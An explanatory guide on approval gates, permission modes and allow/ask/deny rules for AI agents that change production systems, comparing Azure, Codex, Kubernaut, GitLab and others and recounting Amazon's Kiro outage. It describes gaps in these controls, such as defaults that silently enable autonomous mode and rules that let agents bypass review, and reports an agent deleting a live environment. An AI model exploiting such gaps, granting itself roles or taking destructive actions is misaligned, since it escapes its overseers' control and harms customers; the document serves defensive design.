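# Approval allowlists and action gates for AI agents that can change production infrastructure

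## What an action gate is, and the three modes

An action gate checks each action an AI agent requests before the action runs. An agent here is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a command line or a cloud provider's interface. Each request to run a tool with stated arguments is a tool call, and the gate can let the call run, hold it for approval or refuse it. Gates also exist for coding assistants that edit files on a programmer's laptop, but they matter more when the agent has access to production. Production is the live systems and data that customers depend on, as opposed to the staging or test copies that engineers use for trials.

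An agent can handle a change in one of three modes. In suggest mode, the agent proposes the change and a person carries it out. In approve mode, the agent carries out the change, but only after that change is approved. In auto mode, the agent carries out the change without asking a person.

### What an operations agent does

An operations agent takes over some of the work of the engineers who keep a service running. It reads logs and measurements, looks for the cause of a fault and changes the running system to fix it. Microsoft sells one for its Azure cloud, called the Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent. According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, the agent can run any command an engineer could type at Azure's command line, with a few exceptions. For example, it can restart a web application, resize a virtual machine or assign someone an access role.

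Operations teams have long automated such repairs with scripts. A script takes the same steps each time, and its owner can read them before it runs. Microsoft advertises that its agent can respond to the same symptom differently, with a restart in one case and extra capacity in another. Because of this flexibility, nobody can review the agent's commands before the model writes them, which is why the agent needs a gate.

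The running example is an invented online shop. Its web service runs on several servers, a database stores its orders, and a storage volume (in effect a disk rented from the cloud provider) holds invoices and product photographs. The shop's agent can do seven things.

| Action | Effect on the live shop | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs | None, though logs may contain customers' data | None needed |
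| Restart the web service | Stops and starts the program that serves the pages | The service returns by itself; requests in progress may fail |
| Change the number of web servers | Adds or removes capacity | Set the old number again |
| Roll back a release | Replaces the current software with an earlier version | Release the newer version again, if the database still fits it |
| Change a database schema | Alters the tables and columns that hold the orders | Simple for an added column; a dropped column takes its data with it |
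| Grant an access role | Gives a person or program a set of permissions | Revoke the role; whatever its holder did in the meantime stays done |
| Delete a storage volume | Destroys the disk and its contents | None, unless a separate copy exists |

Editing a source file is much less risky. The edit affects no customer until somebody releases it, and version control keeps the earlier text. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* advises users of its coding agent, Codex, to work on a separate branch and commit often so that they can roll back in small steps. Restarting the shop's web service, by contrast, takes effect as soon as the command runs. Other parts of the shop also depend on what the agent changes. If it drops a column that the checkout page reads, checkout fails for every customer, and restoring the old program code will not bring the column back.

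Some effects of an agent's actions reach outside the company's systems. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), which describes a program for running agents under a policy, lists the irreversible side effect among the threats that such a program must handle. Its examples include commands that send, publish, delete or overwrite something. Even a company that can restore an overwritten file from a backup can't take back a message that a customer has already read.

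### One tool call from alert to repair

A gate is possible because a language model produces only text. To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and arguments, and an ordinary program around the model, the host, reads that text and runs the tool. Jin and colleagues build their system on this separation between what the model proposes and what the host authorises, though they claim no formal guarantee of safety. The separation also matters because the agent may read hostile material. Prompt injection is text in that material, such as a line an attacker has planted in a log, meant to give the agent instructions that did not come from its user. It can change what the model proposes, but the host must still authorise the proposal.

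Microsoft illustrates the whole path with a hypothetical incident. At 3:47 a.m. the alerting service PagerDuty reports high memory use on an application named prod-api. The agent acknowledges the alert and investigates. It finds a two-hour climb in memory use to 94 per cent in the monitoring data, no recent release in the deployment history, and a stored note that a restart fixed a similar fault on 15 January. It then posts a proposal to restart the application, with this evidence and Approve and Deny buttons. After an engineer presses Approve, the agent restarts the application, confirms that memory use has fallen to 42 per cent and marks the incident as resolved.

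Each tool call in that sequence goes through the gate. The queries run at once because they only read data, but the gate holds the restart because it changes the system. The measurement at the end is weak evidence that the fault is fixed, since a restart clears a program's memory whatever filled it. A reading of 42 per cent a moment later confirms that the restart took place, but the fault could still return.

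The mode matters only after the agent proposes the restart. In suggest mode, the command remains text, and the engineer runs it from her own account. Microsoft's agent can also file a work item instead of acting, which likewise leaves the action to a person. In approve mode, the host holds the call and runs it when the engineer agrees. In auto mode, the restart happens at about 3:50, and she reads about it in the morning. Microsoft's two run modes, Review and Autonomous, correspond to approve and auto mode.

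Suggest and approve modes carry very different security risks, even though the engineer receives a proposal and makes a decision in both. In suggest mode, the agent needs only read credentials, so a faulty gate cannot lead to a change. In approve mode, as in auto mode, the agent must hold or be able to borrow credentials that can make the change, so the gate has to stop it from using them without approval. Suggest mode takes more of the engineer's time, because she must find the right resource, type or paste the command and check the result. Microsoft describes this work as taking ten minutes after a five-minute investigation.

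An agent in auto mode can still have a gate. Microsoft's agent refuses delete commands whatever its autonomy setting, and sends the user to the Azure portal to do the deletion by hand.

### Product names for the modes

Vendors use these words differently, and OpenAI has changed its own usage within eighteen months. The AI Track's *OpenAI Debuts Codex CLI with 3 Autonomy Modes and $1M Developer Fund* reports that the company launched the Codex command-line tool on 16 April 2025 with three levels of autonomy. OpenAI's launch documentation called them Suggest, Auto Edit and Full Auto. In Suggest, the default, Codex could read files but needed approval for every edit and almost every command. Auto Edit let it change files but not run commands. Full Auto let it do both, with the network switched off and writes confined to the working directory.

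The name of Codex's Suggest mode was misleading, because it was an approve mode by the definitions above. On a 2025 help page, OpenAI described Codex making the edits and running the commands itself once the user had approved them. None of Codex's three launch modes was a suggest mode, in which a person makes the change.

The launch modes also combined two separate controls in one setting. Moving from Suggest to Full Auto made Codex ask for approval less often and introduced a limit on what it could reach. On macOS, the operating system's own sandbox enforced this limit by restricting the program's access to files and the network. On Linux, OpenAI supplied no sandbox by default and recommended that users run Codex in a Docker container.

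OpenAI later separated the sandbox setting from the approval policy. *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a configuration with a key for each. In August 2026 OpenAI removed the deprecated full-auto option from `codex exec`, the command for unattended runs, and pointed users to a sandbox setting instead. The same release added an option named `--approve-for-me`. The current modes, described in OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, are Ask for approval, Approve for me (Auto-review in the settings menu) and Full access. Each mode combines three settings.

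| Current Codex mode | What the agent can reach | When it must ask | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | Files in the workspace; no network | Before going beyond that boundary | The user |
| Approve for me | The same | The same | A reviewing model |
| Full access | Any file on the computer, and the network | Never | Nobody |

Anyone who remembers Full Auto and picks Full access because the names are similar will lose the confinement that Full Auto provided. The table also shows that a product's mode usually combines more than one of the three gate modes. Under Ask for approval, Codex edits files in the workspace in auto mode and uses the network in approve mode. Approve for me counts as auto mode throughout because normally no person answers, although some actions must still pass a check.

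Other vendors use different names for their modes. Snowflake's agent CoCo has Default Approvals, Auto and Bypass Approvals, and Snowflake's *Permission modes* warns that Bypass Approvals lets the agent make destructive changes without asking. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* lists auto, ask, allowlist, full and deny. A team comparing products has to look up what each mode permits, because the name "auto" alone does not show whether anything reviews the action.

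### Permission, approval and who answers

The columns of the Codex table cover three questions that people often confuse: whether the agent can take an action, whether it must ask first, and who or what answers the request. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists a setting for each, `sandbox_mode`, `approval_policy` and `approvals_reviewer`, which an administrator can change independently.

Permission is what a credential technically allows its holder to do, whether or not a gate requires approval first. Approval is a decision about one proposed use of that permission. Two Codex configurations show the difference. Both set the approval policy to `never`, so the agent doesn't ask for approval. If the sandbox is set to `read-only`, the agent can't change anything, but if it is set to `danger-full-access`, the agent can change any file that its user can. An auditor who checks only whether the agent asks for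 approval would miss this difference.

Azure similarly separates permission from consent. An administrator gives permission by assigning roles to the agent's managed identity, an account that belongs to the software rather than to a person. The default role is read-only. The run mode determines whether the agent must ask before acting, and Microsoft states that both the roles and the run mode must allow an action before the agent takes it. If the agent has permission but needs consent, the engineer sees an "Approve action" button. If Azure has rejected the agent's credentials, the engineer sees "Grant permissions" instead, and pressing it reruns the command with the engineer's own credentials. An agent in auto mode can therefore still stop and wait for a person if it lacks permission. If the engineer's roles don't cover the command either, it fails even after the engineer agrees to it.

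Even if the shop requires approval for deleting storage volumes, the agent's credential still allows it to delete them. The agent could delete a volume through any route to the cloud provider that bypasses the gate, and only a narrower credential closes all such routes at once. A sandbox like Codex's would not help much either. The shop's restarts and deletions both go over the network to the same cloud provider, so a boundary around a folder on a laptop does not distinguish between them.

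A person, code or another model can answer a request. A fixed check is code that always gives the same verdict when the call, the policy and the system state it reads are the same. For example, before Microsoft's agent modifies a resource, it checks for a management lock, which an administrator can use to make the resource read-only. If somebody sets a lock overnight, a command that passed on Monday may fail on Tuesday, but the check is still fixed because the state it reads has changed.

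Many fixed checks work from a list. An allowlist names what is permitted, and everything else is held or refused. A denylist names what is refused, and everything else is permitted or held. Microsoft's blocks on delete commands and on Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and keys, form a denylist. Codex's `untrusted` approval policy used an allowlist. Commands that OpenAI had classed as safe reads ran automatically, and the rest needed approval. According to *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (Crosley, 2026), OpenAI retired both the policy and the list on 20 August 2026 and now leaves choices about individual commands to rules that users write. The two kinds of list differ most on commands that nobody anticipated, which an allowlist stops and a denylist alone may let through.

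A model reviewer is a language model that judges whether another model's proposed action should run. Codex's Approve for me uses one, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the arrangement as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent keeps the same sandbox and limits, and the only change is who answers its approval requests. OpenAI says it uses a separate model because training has optimised the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, while the reviewer is used only to judge actions at that boundary. OpenAI also acknowledges that the reviewer provides no deterministic guarantee and can make mistakes, especially in adversarial or unusual situations.

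People also make mistakes at a gate, and they make more as requests pile up and their attention declines, which is called approval fatigue. OpenAI presents the sandbox partly as a remedy, since routine work inside the boundary raises no requests. Two rates describe a gate's errors, whether a person or software answers the requests. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the gate lets through, and the false block rate is the share of acceptable actions that it stops. The two should be read together, because a gate that refused every restart would never let a harmful one through but would leave the shop down until an engineer woke up.

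## Listing what the agent can do and choosing a mode for each action

The shop's table lists the seven actions its engineers want the agent to take. The agent's credentials probably permit many more, and choosing modes for those seven does not restrict the rest. Whoever sets up the gate therefore starts by listing every tool the agent can call, every credential it can reach, and everything each credential permits.

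### The inventory

The list of tools is usually short and not very informative. For example, Microsoft's single built-in tool for the Azure command line covers hundreds of actions, and the credentials determine which of them would succeed.

Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* describes how an agent gets those credentials. An administrator chooses a level, Reader or Privileged, for the resource groups (Azure's containers for related resources) that the agent will look after. At the Privileged level, Azure gives the agent a contributor role for each type of resource it finds in the groups, so the administrator doesn't pick these roles individually. At the Reader level, the agent gets roles for viewing resources and querying logs. At both levels, it also gets the Monitoring Contributor role for the whole subscription, the unit of billing and access that contains the resource groups. With that role,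 even a "Reader" agent can close alerts and change monitoring settings. Closing an alert by mistake doesn't affect the shop's servers, but the engineer on call may never hear about the fault.

An inventory also goes out of date. If somebody adds a resource group to the agent's scope, Azure automatically assigns the agent's roles there. According to Microsoft, an administrator can remove an entire resource group from the scope but not an individual permission. Generating the inventory from the cloud provider's records each time is safer than maintaining it by hand.

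The list should also include borrowed credentials. Only someone with the SRE Agent Administrator role can lend credentials to the Azure agent, but in a deep investigation that person can lend them with one click for every operation until the task ends. Microsoft also lets users connect the agent to accounts on Amazon's and Google's clouds, under names such as aws-production, and somebody has to look up what each account permits.

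Product pages don't list the passwords stored on the machine where an agent runs, but an agent that can read a configuration file can use the database password inside it. Read-only actions can therefore be dangerous, which is why Microsoft's block on Key Vault covers them too.

Kubernaut, an open-source program that uses a language model to repair Kubernetes clusters, is a useful example of a published inventory. Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs across many machines. Kubernaut's *Security & RBAC* lists the permissions of each component, and the components run under separate accounts. One way of installing it creates 13 basic roles, two more if the operator turns on monitoring, and another for an optional integration. An auditor can compare that list with what the cluster contains.

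### The Kiro incident at Amazon

The Financial Times blamed an AI agent for a December 2025 interruption in Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), but Amazon blamed permissions that were broader than expected. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* covers both accounts.

Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers use, and that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment. The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer who ran them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Other employees told the newspaper about another outage involving a different Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer.

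The report came out late on 19 February 2026, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, and Amazon replied the next day. Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the event affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Cost Explorer shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon also said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

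The two accounts agree on more than the argument between them suggests. Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro was involved, and its new peer review fits the claim that nobody else had to approve the change. Several points remain in dispute or unknown:

- Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment, as TechTarget points out.
- Amazon calls the interruption brief but gives no duration to set against the reported 13 hours.
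- Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Yet The Decoder also reports Amazon telling the Financial Times that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. The statements are compatible only if an incident that customers never notice doesn't count as affecting AWS.
- Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Neither side has said whether it asked on that occasion.

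A similar argument followed in March over outages of Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss them. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was unrelated to AI.

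Amazon's version of the December incident is more useful to someone setting up a gate, because it describes a failure of inventory, in which a role permitted something that AWS did not expect. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage by hand. But an engineer who knows that customers are using a service will rarely try to repair it by deleting it, so a role that is too broad can go unnoticed for years while only people hold it. An agent may try repairs that engineers would never consider, so it may need narrower permissions than they do.

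If Kiro did ask for authorisation, the engineer who had started the work presumably gave it. Under peer review, a second person with no stake in finishing the task answers the request instead.

### Sorting actions by the damage they can do

Once the inventory is complete, a team can sort the actions by whether they can be undone, how much they affect and which environment they touch.

An action marked "can be undone" should also have an estimate of how long undoing it takes. The deletion that took down AWS's Cost Explorer was reversible in the sense that customers got the service back, but they waited 13 hours for it, according to the Financial Times. For the shop, restoring the previous number of web servers takes a minute or two. Restoring a database from last night's copy may take hours, and the shop loses the orders placed since that copy was made.

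An action's impact often depends on its arguments. Scaling an online shop from six web servers to five is harmless on a quiet night, but scaling it to zero takes it offline. Both changes use the same command and are reversed the same way, and a list organized by command name would assign them the same mode.

The environment is usually the easiest of these to establish. If the agent drops a column in the staging database, someone loses an afternoon at most. But staging is safer only if its credential can't reach production. If the shop's two environments share a storage volume or an administrator account, an action in staging can damage production, and the team should classify it as a production action.

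GitLab, a platform for storing and releasing source code, uses a simpler scheme for the agents that run on it. Its *Agent tool governance*, which documents a beta feature, divides tools into three categories.

| GitLab category | What its tools do | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Retrieve or display information | Always Allow |
| Write | Create or modify resources | Always Ask |
| Delete | Delete or irreversibly remove resources | Always Ask |

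An administrator can also set a tool to Always Deny, which hides it from the agent. The three categories are easy to understand and to apply to a long list of tools, but they would not separate the shop's actions very well. Reading logs would count as Read, deleting the volume as Delete, and the other five actions as Write, so adding a web server would get the same treatment as granting somebody administrator rights. Write and Delete also share a default, so the difference between them has no effect until an administrator changes one of the settings.

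GitLab's categories apply to tools rather than to individual calls, which suits a platform where each tool does one narrow thing. This approach works badly for a tool that runs whatever database command the agent writes, because the same tool can add a column or drop one. A team with such a tool has to classify the commands that go through it or replace it with several narrower tools.

GitLab's page is also unclear about how unconfigured tools are handled. It lists the default matrix as the last step in resolving a rule, which would mean that an unconfigured write tool needs approval. But it then gives Always Allow as the default for a tool with no rule at any level. An administrator can check which applies by having the agent call a harmless write tool in a trial project with no rules.

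### Azure's run modes and their defaults

Microsoft ties the mode to what started the agent's work. An Azure administrator chooses Review or Autonomous for each scheduled task and for each incident response plan, which tells the agent which alerts to handle and how.

According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, Review mode holds only Azure infrastructure operations for approval, such as Azure command-line and Kubernetes commands. The agent can still send an email, post to Teams or query an outside data source without approval. In Microsoft's example of the 3:47 a.m. alert, the agent acknowledges the PagerDuty incident before any engineer has approved anything. Acknowledging an alert normally stops it from paging the next person. To hold such actions for approval, an administrator must add a policy for the individual tool or a hook, which is a custom check that runs before or after a tool call.

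A new agent starts in Review mode, but new response plans and scheduled tasks start in Autonomous mode. The agent's own mode applies only when a plan or task has no mode set. An administrator could therefore create an agent, see Review in its settings, accept the defaults in a response plan and end up with an agent that repairs production without asking for approval.

That outcome requires write permissions, which an agent at the Reader level lacks. If the agent is at the Privileged level and the team hasn't changed the response plan, only Microsoft's blocked commands and any locks or tool policies the team has set can stop it from making a change based on its diagnosis.

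Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents and security alerts. Its setup guide, *Step 4*, tells users to select Review and warns that "Autonomous is the default."

Microsoft used to document stricter defaults. In a 2025 post about the preview version, it said that by default the agent never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval. Microsoft's *Run modes*, an earlier version of the current page, listed Review as the default for response plans. It also described the agent's global mode as a ceiling, so no plan could be Autonomous while the agent was set to Review. In the current version, the global mode is only a fallback. However, a Standard User who creates a scheduled task through Azure's API still can't choose a mode above the agent's own. This limit doesn't apply to administrators, and Azure doesn't repeat the check when somebody edits the task or when it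 runs.

A team that set up its agent under the earlier rules may still believe that the global setting protects it. The documentation doesn't make clear when the software changed or what happened to existing plans. The current pages also don't fully agree. The copy on Microsoft's Learn site says that users don't set run modes at the agent level, but further down it describes the global mode that they set when creating the agent. The team should check the mode of every plan and task, and confirm it with a harmless change to a test resource.

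### Kubernaut's approval policy

If the mode depends on the trigger, a restart and a schema change that come up in the same incident get the same mode. Kubernaut instead bases the mode on where a repair would take place and what it would change. It is a much smaller project than Azure's agent, and its entry with OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, suggests one person maintains it. But its policy is public and short enough to check line by line.

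Kubernaut's *Human Approval* describes the policy supplied with version 1.1. Kubernetes divides a cluster into partitions called namespaces, which an operator can label as production. The policy requires approval for every repair in a production namespace. In any namespace, it also requires approval for changes to a Node (one of the cluster's machines) or a StatefulSet (which runs programs that keep data, such as databases), and for repairs where the model has not named the resource to be repaired. Other repairs in staging, development and test namespaces go ahead without approval.

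A policy like this depends on correct labels. Kubernaut's *Rego Policies*, which covers version 1.4, explains that an unlabelled namespace gets its environment from its name if the name follows a convention such as "prod" or "staging". Otherwise Kubernaut records the environment as unknown. The documentation includes an extra rule for names ending in "-prod", which implies that the standard rules don't recognise them. One of Kubernaut's sample policies for that version waives approval outside production. If the shop's namespace were called shop-prod and nobody had labelled it, an agent under that sample policy could repair the live shop without approval, so a policy should treat an unknown environment as production.

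Kubernaut's model also outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1 for the repair it chooses. In version 1.1, raising the approval threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 did not change which repairs needed approval, because the supplied policy defined a test for high confidence but never used it. The documentation warned about this, but an operator who missed the warning could easily have believed that the higher threshold made the cluster safer. An earlier check did reject repairs with confidence below 0.7, a threshold operators could not change.

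Kubernaut's version 1.4 documentation is inconsistent about whether low confidence triggers a request for approval. One page describes a "typical starter policy" under which Kubernaut asks for approval whenever confidence falls below 0.8. *Rego Policies* says the confidence test is unused unless the operator adds a few lines, which it provides. According to both pages, the operator supplies the policy file, so the threshold matters only if that file refers to it. Operators could already supply their own policy in version 1.1, according to Kubernaut's *AIAnalysis Approval Policy*, but version 1.4 adds an optional check in which another model can stop a repair that the policy would have allowed.

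A confidence threshold is not a good basis for choosing a mode. The model produces its confidence score the same way it produces its diagnosis, so a mistake in one is likely to carry over into the other. If it misreads the logs, it may give a wrong diagnosis a high score. An attacker who can plant text in those logs can try to raise the score as well as change the proposed action. The score could become useful if a team compared it with results, for example by checking how many of the repairs proposed at 0.9 had worked. Even then, it would measure only how often the model is right. A restart and a deletion might both have a score of 0.95, but being wrong one time in twenty is acceptable for restarts and not for deletions.

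Low confidence is still a reasonable ground for requesting approval for an action that the gate would otherwise let run, but high confidence should not exempt an action from a check that its consequences call for. Kubernaut's published rule works this way, since it can add a request for approval but can't remove one.

### When asking is worth the delay

Asking has a cost, because the fault continues while the agent waits and somebody has to stop what they are doing. It has a benefit only when the reviewer stops something harmful. Let *p* be the chance that the proposed action causes serious harm, *L* the loss if it does, *c* the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action, and *D* the cost of the delay. Asking pays when

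*c* × *p* × *L* > *D*

Suppose an action has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a $100,000 loss, and waiting for approval costs $200. The expected loss without a review is 0.005 × $100,000 = $500. A reviewer who catches half of the harmful actions saves $250 on average, which is more than the cost of waiting. A reviewer who catches a tenth saves only $50, so the company loses $150 on average each time the agent asks. The reviewer has to catch at least 40 per cent of the harmful actions for the review to cover its cost.

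The catch rate is one minus the reviewer's miss rate. It is the hardest of the four numbers to guess, because a team rarely notices the bad requests it approved if they caused no harm. It also falls as approval fatigue sets in, so each unnecessary request for one action makes reviewers less likely to catch bad requests for other actions.

The harm from delay, *D*, includes the chance that nobody answers. Kubernaut's approval requests expire after 15 minutes by default, and the repair then counts as failed. If the shop's only engineer on call is asleep, a request sent at 3:47 a.m. may expire unanswered, which blocks the repair just as a rejection would. *D* also includes false blocks, where reviewers reject good repairs.

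If the answer is negative, withholding the permission may still be better than letting the agent act alone, because the rule compares asking only with auto mode. In the example, auto mode has an expected cost of 500. Asking the poor reviewer costs 650, of which 450 is losses the reviewer fails to prevent and 200 is delay. If an engineer could make the change herself for 300, including the delay and the risk of her own mistakes, suggest mode would cost less than either.

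The formula also treats a loss of 100,000 as a thousand times worse than a loss of 100. That is roughly true for a large company, but a loss that would put a small company out of business deserves far more weight than its expected value suggests.

### Modes for the shop's seven actions

A real shop could only guess at the numbers, but rough guesses are enough for most of the actions. Suppose restarting one web server at a time has a 1 per cent chance of making things worse, which would cost 2,000 in lost sales. A reviewer who caught every bad restart would save an average of only 20 per request. Fifteen minutes of a failing checkout while the agent waits for approval would probably cost more than that, so the restart can run in auto mode.

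Deleting the storage volume is the opposite case. Nobody is waiting for it, so a delay for approval does almost no harm. If there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the agent has picked the wrong volume, and the invoices and photographs are worth 1,000,000, the expected loss is 5,000. Asking for approval is worthwhile even if the reviewer catches only a tenth of these mistakes, but that still leaves an expected loss of 4,500. It is better to remove the agent's permission to delete volumes and have a person do it on the rare occasions when the shop needs it.

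| Action in production | Mode | Conditions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Auto | Only logs without passwords, and without customers' data where possible |
| Restart the web service | Auto | One server at a time, with a limit on repeated restarts |
| Change the number of web servers | Auto within a range; approve outside it | A minimum keeps the shop online, and a maximum limits the bill |
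| Roll back a release | Approve | The earlier version may not fit the current database |
| Change a database schema | Approve for an added column; suggest for a dropped one | Only the added column is easy to undo |
| Grant an access role | Suggest | A new role can change what the agent itself is able to do |
| Delete a storage volume | Suggest | There may be no way back |

Rolling back a release is the hardest action to assign a mode. If a faulty release has broken checkout, the company loses sales every minute, and a quick rollback is often the best repair. The engineers could let the agent roll back in auto mode when the release changed nothing in the database, if their release system records this reliably. Until they trust that record, they should approve each rollback.

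Granting a role is easier to undo than deleting a volume, but it still comes under suggest mode because an agent that can assign roles may be able to give itself any of the permissions its owners withheld. If it did, none of the other rows in the inventory could be relied on. Microsoft treats role assignment as an ordinary write command, so in Autonomous mode the Azure agent could assign roles without asking if its identity had the right to do so.

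In staging, the first five actions can run in auto mode if the team can rebuild the environment and its credentials work nowhere else. Role grants should stay in suggest mode there too, because cloud providers often manage access for staging and production in one place.

The inventory will contain many actions that aren't in any of the seven rows, such as changing a firewall or closing an alert. For each one, the team can remove the permission or, if the credential can't be narrowed that far, have the gate hold the action until someone has chosen a mode for it.

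## Writing the allow, ask and deny rules

An organization has to turn its table of modes into rules that a program can apply to a single tool call. Jin and colleagues define a rule as three conditions and an outcome. The conditions concern the tool's name, its arguments and the state of the running agent, and the rule matches a call only if all three hold. The outcome is allow, which means the call runs; ask, which means it waits for approval; or deny, which means it is refused.

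An action in auto mode needs an allow rule, and an action in approve mode needs an ask rule. The gate should deny the call for an action in suggest mode, so that the agent has to give its command to a person as text.

Each rule is easy to read, but a policy of twenty rules is harder because the outcome also depends on which rule takes precedence when several match and on what happens when none does. Products differ on both points.

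### Which rule wins

Suppose the shop lets the agent restart any web server but wants a person to approve changes to web-1, which also runs the nightly payments job. A restart of web-1 then matches both an allow rule and an ask rule.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. The restart would therefore wait for approval, even if the allow rule were narrower than the ask rule. Codex would also ask for approval, because it applies the most restrictive matching rule, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. TanStack, which publishes open-source libraries for programmers, uses the same order as Claude Code in its sandbox policies.

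Azure's agent checks allow rules before ask rules, according to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, so it would restart web-1 without asking. Docker's *Permissions* gives the same order for Docker's agent and tells users to narrow or remove the allow rule wherever they want confirmation.

When rules conflict, Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, applies the one with the highest score. As Google's *Policy engine* explains, the author of a rule gives it a priority from 0 to 999, and the program divides that by 1,000 and adds 4 for a user's rule or 5 for an administrator's. An administrator's rule with priority 20 scores 5.020 and beats a user's rule with priority 999, which scores 4.999. But if the same user writes an allow rule at 200 and a conflicting deny rule at 100, the allow rule wins, so you can't tell whether a deny rule will take effect without checking the priorities of the other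 rules.

The order also determines how a team can write exceptions. If the strictest matching rule takes precedence, the team can allow a broad group of commands and deny or ask about a few of them, but it can't deny a broad group and allow a few. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule for every AWS command also blocks a harmless listing of stored files, even though a narrower rule allows it. In Azure and Docker, a broad allow rule can have deny exceptions but not ask exceptions.

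For production, checking ask rules before allow rules is safer, because overlaps are easy to miss in a long policy. A missed overlap then causes an unnecessary approval request, rather than letting through a change that somebody had decided to review. Microsoft's order is still useful because it lets a user who has already validated a tool skip further requests for it.

### What happens when no rule matches

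The allow rules form an allowlist when the default verdict is deny or ask, and the deny rules form a denylist when the default is allow.

TanStack makes this an explicit setting that defaults to ask, and recommends deny for untrusted or production runs. Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, always denies by default. Its rules are written in Cedar, a language with two effects, permit and forbid. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that a request fails if any forbid rule matches it or if no permit rule does. Cedar has no ask verdict, so a company that wants a person to approve some calls has to arrange that outside Cedar.

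Docker's program labels each call as safe, destructive or unknown, and its mode determines what happens to calls that match no rule. In "balanced" mode, the program runs those labelled safe and asks for confirmation before running the others. In "restricted" mode, meant for runs with nobody present, it refuses any not labelled safe. In "autonomous" mode, it runs them all. The author of an agent's configuration file can make autonomous mode the default, even in a file the user downloaded, but the user's own setting takes precedence.

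In the system that Jin and colleagues describe, if a call passes the basic safety checks and no rule matches it, the program asks for confirmation when the tool's definition requires it and otherwise allows the call. Whoever registered the tool therefore chose its default, perhaps without thinking of this as a security decision.

When an allowlist is missing a rule, it blocks useful work. Suppose the shop's pages show old prices and the agent tries to clear the page cache, an action nobody thought to list. The gate blocks the call and the old prices stay up, but the engineers soon learn that they need to add a rule.

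A denylist permits any action that nobody thought to forbid. If the shop's list refuses every command that deletes something, the agent can still set the number of web servers to zero. That takes the shop offline, and the engineers learn about the gap from the outage. A denylist also gets worse if nobody updates it, because the agent can use new commands from the cloud provider and tools that colleagues connect until someone blocks them.

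In production, an allowlist's failures usually do less harm than a denylist's, but blocking a repair at 3:47 a.m. may still do a lot. Asking for approval by default reduces that harm if somebody is available to answer. TanStack recommends this default for actions that are usually fine but sometimes dangerous, because nobody then has to list every safe command.

### Azure's tool access policies

Microsoft's Azure agent has three levels of rules. Administrators can write global allow, ask and deny rules, which cover the whole agent. The other two levels accept only allow rules. Whoever creates a custom agent, a specialised agent within the product, can add them for that agent, and any user can add them for a single conversation.

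Microsoft says the narrower rules can never weaken a global deny, but they can cancel a global ask because the agent checks allow rules before ask rules. For example, if an administrator requires approval for a Kubernetes deployment command, an on-call engineer can waive it for the rest of a conversation. Microsoft presents this as a temporary override for on-call engineers, but according to the documentation, any user can do it.

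Hooks, the custom checks that run before a tool call, take priority over all these rules. The result then depends on the run mode.

| What applies to the call | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| A hook returns allow | Runs, even against a global deny | The same |
| A hook returns ask | A person must approve | A person must approve |
| A hook returns deny | Refused | Refused |
| A global deny rule | Refused | Refused |
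| An allow rule at any level | Runs | Runs |
| A global ask rule | A person must approve | Runs |
| No rule, and the tool normally needs approval | A person must approve | Runs |
| No rule, and the tool doesn't need approval | Runs | Runs |

In Autonomous mode, the agent approves its own request whenever an ask rule matches (sixth row). New response plans start in this mode, so an administrator could write an ask rule for schema changes and never receive a request from a new plan. To make a person approve the change in either mode, the administrator needs a hook that returns ask.

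Products handle ask rules differently when no one is monitoring the agent. Gemini CLI treats an ask rule as a denial when it runs without a user. Claude Code still asks for approval, even in auto mode. A team moving a policy between products should check this first, because the word "ask" will look the same in both files.

As the first row shows, a hook in Azure can override a deny rule. Only administrators can create hooks there, and the agent logs every override, but a faulty hook that returns allow too readily also disables the deny rules. In Claude Code, a deny rule still blocks a call that an ordinary hook has allowed. Anthropic documents one exception, for extensions called mods, which can approve a call despite a deny rule if the user has neither centrally managed settings nor a company login.

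Azure's policies work as a denylist when there are no rules for ordinary tools. An administrator can't turn them into an allowlist by denying everything, because no allow rule can override the deny. A global ask rule for every tool would create an allowlist in Review mode, where allow rules would take precedence and everything else would wait for a person's approval. In Autonomous mode it would stop nothing, so an allowlist would need a hook.

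### What a rule can match

The simplest rules match a tool's name, but a rule that limits the number of web servers must also check that number. Rules in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which are written in Cedar, can do this. In AWS's example, only a user named John may use a refund tool, and only for refunds of $500 or less. The Cedar rule checks the caller's name and whether the amount is below $500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500, which the written requirement permits. This error is harmless, but it shows that a rule can differ from the sentence it came from. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) advertises automatic conversion of ordinary language into Cedar. Anyone who uses this feature should test the values on either side of every limit.

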